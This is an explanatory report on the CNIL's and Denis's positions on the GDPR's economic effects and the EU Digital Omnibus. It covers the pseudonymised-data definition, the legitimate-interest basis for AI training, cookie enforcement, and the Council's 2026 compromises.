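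Draghi's figure of 20% for the extra cost of data matches a result by Mert Demirer and colleagues. Their paper, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without it. The economists calculated that data would have had to become 20% more expensive, on average, for firms to cut back by that much.

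The 20% is an estimate of how strongly the law discouraged firms from keeping data, not a recorded expense. It applies only to data, so firms' total costs rose much less. Lawmakers also intended some of the cutback in data. The same deleted records can appear as a cost in Draghi's speech and as a benefit in Denis's testimony, and the cloud provider's figures cannot show how many of them anyone would have used.

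Draghi cited the 20% straight after speaking about training AI on public web data, but the figure has little to do with that kind of training. Demirer and colleagues measured data that ordinary firms stored in the cloud, such as customer records, before the boom in generative AI. A developer that scrapes the web faces different legal problems and costs. Their findings are more relevant to companies that want to train or adapt models on their own business data. Those companies may have deleted some of it years ago, or never collected it. Demirer and colleagues also found that firms use data and computing together, so those that kept less data also did less computing.

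There is little direct evidence about AI companies. James Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups and found that those with customers in Europe were more likely to have shifted resources to deal with the GDPR. A survey like this can show that the law took up founders' time and money, but not whether their companies would otherwise have grown faster.

### How the CNIL counts the benefits

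Since 2023 the CNIL has had a team of three economists, who study business models that rely on personal data and the economic effects of the CNIL's own decisions. In May 2025 Denis opened a CNIL conference on the GDPR's economic effects. About a hundred people attended and more than 350 followed online, according to the CNIL's summary, *GDPR: What Economic Impact?*. Dorothée Rouzet, chief economist of the French Treasury, spoke about the GDPR's effects on the economy. Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, spoke about AI. One of the two round tables dealt with innovation, competition and trust. Denis drew on this conference when she admitted that research points more to costs.

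That imbalance reflects the size of the costs, but also the fact that they are easier to measure than the benefits. A company knows what it pays its lawyers, and an economist can count the apps that disappear from a store, but frauds that were prevented are hard to count. In 2025, the CNIL's economists tried to estimate one such benefit. The GDPR obliges organisations to tell people when a serious data breach puts them at high risk, so that they can change passwords or watch their bank accounts. The CNIL estimated that this duty had prevented between €90 million and €219 million of losses from identity theft in France since 2018, and between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU as a whole. Companies, which often bear the cost of fraud, received 82% of the gain.

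The range is wide because it is uncertain how much warnings reduce identity theft, and the CNIL had to rely on earlier research for that effect, notably on American notification laws. The estimate also leaves out the GDPR's other effects, including any gain in public trust, so it does not measure the law's total benefit. But it comes from the authority that enforces the law, so it would be more persuasive if outside economists reached a similar figure with European data.

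Denis cited another security benefit in April 2026. Organisations had reported 45 breaches affecting more than a million people each in 2025, up from 35 the year before. She said that measures such as a second proof of identity at login could have prevented 80% of these breaches. The CNIL began requiring this second proof for remote access to very large databases in 2025 and checking for it in 2026. Her estimate shows the value of good security, but not that the GDPR had already delivered it, since the breaches happened in the law's seventh and eighth years. If large breaches become rarer now that the CNIL checks logins, Denis will have much stronger evidence that the law improves security.

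Francesco Decarolis and a co-author, Firullo, take a less favourable view. In *Unlocking growth*, published by the law firm Clifford Chance, they conclude that a decade of European data regulation has brought "at best, mixed results". Draghi complains that the EU has no common method for weighing the costs of a new law against its benefits. He recommends a single method for the Commission, Parliament and member states, and says that the EU cannot properly assess the extra burden on small firms without one. Denis also has an interest in better measurement, because the benefits she cites are the ones economists have counted least.

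## What does Denis accept and reject in the Digital Omnibus?

Denis accepts in principle that the EU can adjust the GDPR. She rejects two changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025: a narrower definition of personal data, and a transfer of the cookie rules that would leave Ireland and one or two other countries to police the largest platforms. She has had two hearings since then, in December 2025 and April 2026, and did not say at either what she thinks of the proposals on AI training.

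### What the Commission proposed

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as a simplification of EU digital law. One proposal amends the AI Act and another amends data law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the main changes to the GDPR:

- Pseudonymised data, which no longer carry names or other direct identifiers, would stop being personal data for an organisation that has no means of re-identifying people.
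- Companies could rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, under certain conditions.
- The rules on cookies, the small files that let websites recognise visitors, would move into the GDPR from the ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications. People could also set their choice once, in their browser.

The Commission also wanted an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets by accident.

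The AI Act proposal moved faster. The EU institutions reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and member states confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The changes, which postpone some of the Act's deadlines, took effect in July.

### Denis's first reaction

In December 2025 the deputy Marietta Karamanli asked Denis how to stop simplification from becoming deregulation. Denis replied that the CNIL was not hostile in principle to adjusting the GDPR, especially now that the EU has so many digital laws. But she warned deputies not to give in to foreign criticism by undoing European rules, which she said would not automatically create European champions. She argued that weaker rules would give people less control over their data and strengthen the largest companies. She also wanted the law to stay predictable, and told the Assemblée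 nationale that the EU should not narrow core concepts such as the definition of personal data or the right of access.

Denis cited the objection form that regulators had obtained from Meta as an example of Europe holding its ground. They had told the company it would lose a market of 450 million consumers if it did not respect the GDPR. Denis added that Europe provides 25% of the big American platforms' revenue. But the example is a weak argument against the Omnibus, because the Commission's provision on AI training also included an unconditional right to object.

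Denis said that the CNIL would set out its red lines once the EDPB had given its opinion, early in 2026. She set them out in a March interview, reported by Newman (2026) in *EU cookie regulation at risk if centralized in Ireland*, and at greater length before deputies in April.

### A hospital sends records to a startup

Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the coded records to an AI startup, which wants to train a model that predicts complications after surgery. The hospital keeps the list that links codes to names, and the startup has no way to get it. The records are still personal data for the hospital, and the dispute is about whether they are also personal data for the startup.

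The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar transfer on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money when a Spanish bank collapsed and sent them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if it has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The same dataset can therefore be personal data for one organisation and not for another, as the Italian law firm Legance (2026) explains. The SRB should still have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depends on what the sender knows.

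Under this judgment, the startup probably holds no personal data, even if identifying the patients is not strictly impossible. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, restates that a means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. For example, EU law on sharing health data forbids users to re-identify patients. The hospital must still tell patients about the startup. If the startup passes the records to an insurer that can recognise the patients, the transfer makes the records personal data for both the insurer and the startup.

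The Commission would write the Court's test into the GDPR's definition of personal data, so the GDPR would again not apply to the startup. But the Commission's text adds that data do not become personal for one holder merely because a later recipient could identify people. The law firm White & Case (2026) also notes that under the current GDPR organisations should consider "all" the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, while the new wording leaves out "all".

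Denis defends what she calls the current binary rule, under which data are personal if they can be used to identify someone and anonymous if nobody can link them to a person. Since the hospital can link the records to its patients, the startup would hold personal data too. It would need a legal basis and an exception from the ban on processing health data, and would have to secure the records and respond when patients exercise their rights.

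| | Does the startup hold personal data? | What if it sends the records to an insurer that can identify patients? |
|---|---|---|
| SRB judgment | Only if it has means of identifying patients that it is reasonably likely to use | They become personal data for the insurer and, through the transfer, for the startup |
| Commission's text | Same test, but part of the GDPR's definition | They are personal data for the insurer, but this possibility alone does not make them so for the startup |
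| Binary rule | Yes, because the hospital can identify patients | They were personal data all along |

### Does the proposal go further than the Court?

Denis told deputies in April that the Commission "over-transposes" the SRB judgment without considering all the harm this would do. The same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, she said, and each would have to judge its own ability to identify people. She asked how much effort makes identification unreasonable, and noted that the answer would change with technology. Some organisations would treat personal data as anonymous out of opportunism or because they misunderstood the rules, and would risk fines if the CNIL disagreed. The people concerned would lose the GDPR's protection, even though organisations could pass the data on to other companies, including foreign ones.

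The Commission's sentence on later recipients supports the charge that it went beyond the Court. But most of Denis's other criticisms apply equally to the Court's judgment. The Court accepted that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, so deleting the Commission's text would not restore a binary rule. Organisations also already have to make uncertain judgments about identification, as AI developers do under the CNIL's guidance when they think a model is anonymous.

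The counterargument to Denis is that, under existing case law, whether data is personal already depends on whether its holder can identify the person, so writing this test into the GDPR would bring certainty. The Court had moved in this direction by 2016, in the Breyer case, when it asked whether a website operator had legal means of identifying visitors from their internet addresses. With the test in the GDPR, a startup would at least know which rule applied, and a national authority could not easily insist on a stricter one.

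The startup would not know whether it passed the test. Hospital records contain admission dates and rare diagnoses, and somebody who compared them with local news reports might recognise a patient. The startup would need to know how much detail the hospital has to remove, and a definition cannot specify that. The Commission planned to set the technical criteria itself, with the EDPB's help.

### The regulators' joint opinion

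The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus on 11 February 2026. They opposed the new definition of personal data, saying it would narrow the concept and go against established case law. They wrote that a definition should set out what personal data is, not what it is not. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they also objected to letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data fall outside the law. The EDPB was already updating its guidance on pseudonymised data.

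The two bodies were more favourable on AI training. They supported a provision on legitimate interest as long as it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

The joint opinion's position on the AI provisions is not necessarily Denis's. The CNIL is a member of the EDPB, and in April she cited the opinion to support her attack on the definition. But a deputy had asked her about the whole opinion, and she addressed only the definition, which she called the most essential point in the Omnibus for the CNIL. She did not mention the AI provisions. In December she had talked about Meta's AI training without saying whether the GDPR needed a new rule on it.

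An article on legitimate interest would change little for French developers, since the CNIL already lets them use that basis. The exception for sensitive data would matter more, because the CNIL relies on a judgment about search engines to tolerate such data in scraped training sets. The June draft would let developers process sensitive data if they had tried to avoid collecting them and erased any they found. If erasing the data would mean rebuilding the model, developers could instead stop the data from appearing in its outputs.

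### Who would police cookies?

The CNIL can currently fine Google over cookies without waiting for the Irish authority, because cookies fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which the GDPR's rule on lead authorities does not cover. Denis told the Assemblée nationale in April that moving cookies into the GDPR looks coherent on paper but in practice would leave enforcement to two or three authorities, such as those of Ireland and Luxembourg. The CNIL alone had received 2,000 complaints about trackers in three years, and she asked how one or two authorities could handle the complaints of 27 countries.

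This overstates the change, since the CNIL would remain the lead authority for companies based in France. The number of complaints also looks manageable. If people across the EU complained about trackers as often as the French do, there would be about 4,400 complaints a year, far fewer than the CNIL receives on all subjects.

The CNIL's record is a better argument. Since 2019 it has imposed 48 sanctions over cookies, with fines totaling €953 million, including €903 million against the largest foreign platforms. Cookie cases account for most of the value of the CNIL's fines since 2018. With the move, the CNIL would lose its strongest power over American companies, and Ireland might not use it as readily. This also gives Denis an institutional interest in the outcome. She acknowledged at the same hearing that cooperation with Ireland now works, and mentioned an Irish fine of about €530 million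 against TikTok.

Denis left the question on browser settings to Thomas Dautieu, the CNIL's director of legal support. He said a single setting would spare people from endless banners but would force them to accept or refuse everything. Someone might want to accept cookies on cultural sites and refuse them in online shops. The CNIL was discussing finer controls with companies.

### Businesses and campaigners

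Business associations want the reform to go further. More than 30 of them, led by DIGITALEUROPE, signed a joint appeal in 2026 for clearer rules on legitimate interest, pseudonymised data and research. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Czech signatory AAVIT, says uncertainty could drive investment and talent out of Europe. The associations preferred a delay to a hurried text that left these questions open.

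In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Barczentewicz (2026) argues that the Council's drafts give more power to interpret the law to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. Denis sees regulators' guidance as the source of legal certainty, but Barczentewicz sees it as a cause of much of the trouble, so more guidance from the EDPB would not reassure him.

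European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, called in March 2026 for the EU to reject the Omnibus entirely. Its paper *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that even a softened text could weaken safeguards in practice. Denis criticizes particular provisions but has not called for the whole proposal to be rejected, and she still accepts that the GDPR can change.

### What the governments changed

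Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, deleted the new definition in their first compromise in February 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports. The compromise also removed the Commission's power to set criteria for pseudonymised data. Denis attacked the definition in March and April, after governments had dropped it from their draft, but Parliament could still bring it back.

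A second compromise, dated 15 April, also dropped the article on AI training. This went further than the EDPB had asked. By late June, the draft recitals, which explain a law but lack the force of its articles, said that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate". Ambassadors were due to approve the text, but Germany and seven other countries, including Italy and Poland but not France, asked for more time.

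Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July. Its compromise of 3 September restored the AI provision and stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify anyone, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026).

On 21 October the Council adopted its negotiating position. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and an assessment of the effects beforehand, and privacy was not its main concern.

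Denis got what she wanted on cookies. The rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive, and national data protection authorities will enforce them, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Council also dropped the browser signal, which France and Germany had opposed as a threat to European businesses. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click and could not ask them again for four months. Some uses, such as a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, would no longer need consent.

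Denis got only part of what she wanted on the definition of personal data. The GDPR's wording stays the same, but a new Article 25a brings back much of the Commission's idea for pseudonymised data. The hospital's coded records would still be personal data for the hospital, but not for a startup that cannot identify the patients. If the startup sent the records to an insurer that could identify them, it would be processing personal data. A startup that worked only on the hospital's instructions would remain under the GDPR whether or not it could identify the patients. These limits address her worry about data being passed to third parties. The EDPB would also explain how to pseudonymise data properly, a task the Commission had wanted to lead.

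The Council's text would also make it easier for organisations to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. One example of abuse in the June draft was someone who asks for data hoping to be refused so that they can demand compensation. A rule limited to such cases would do little harm to the right Denis wanted to protect, but organisations could be tempted to apply the rule more broadly.

The AI article, now Article 88bis, confirms that developers may rely on legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and says it would make AI processing automatically lawful. That reading is too strong if, as KIberblick reports, developers must still weigh their interest against people's rights. But noyb is right that the safeguards the article mentions, including the right to object, already exist in the GDPR. Some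 business lawyers are also unhappy. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original AI proposals create more problems than they solve.

As of early December 2026, none of this was law. The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot start negotiating with the Council until it has done so, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline its leaders set in March. Until Parliament and the Council agree, a hospital that wants to share coded records has to rely on the SRB judgment.
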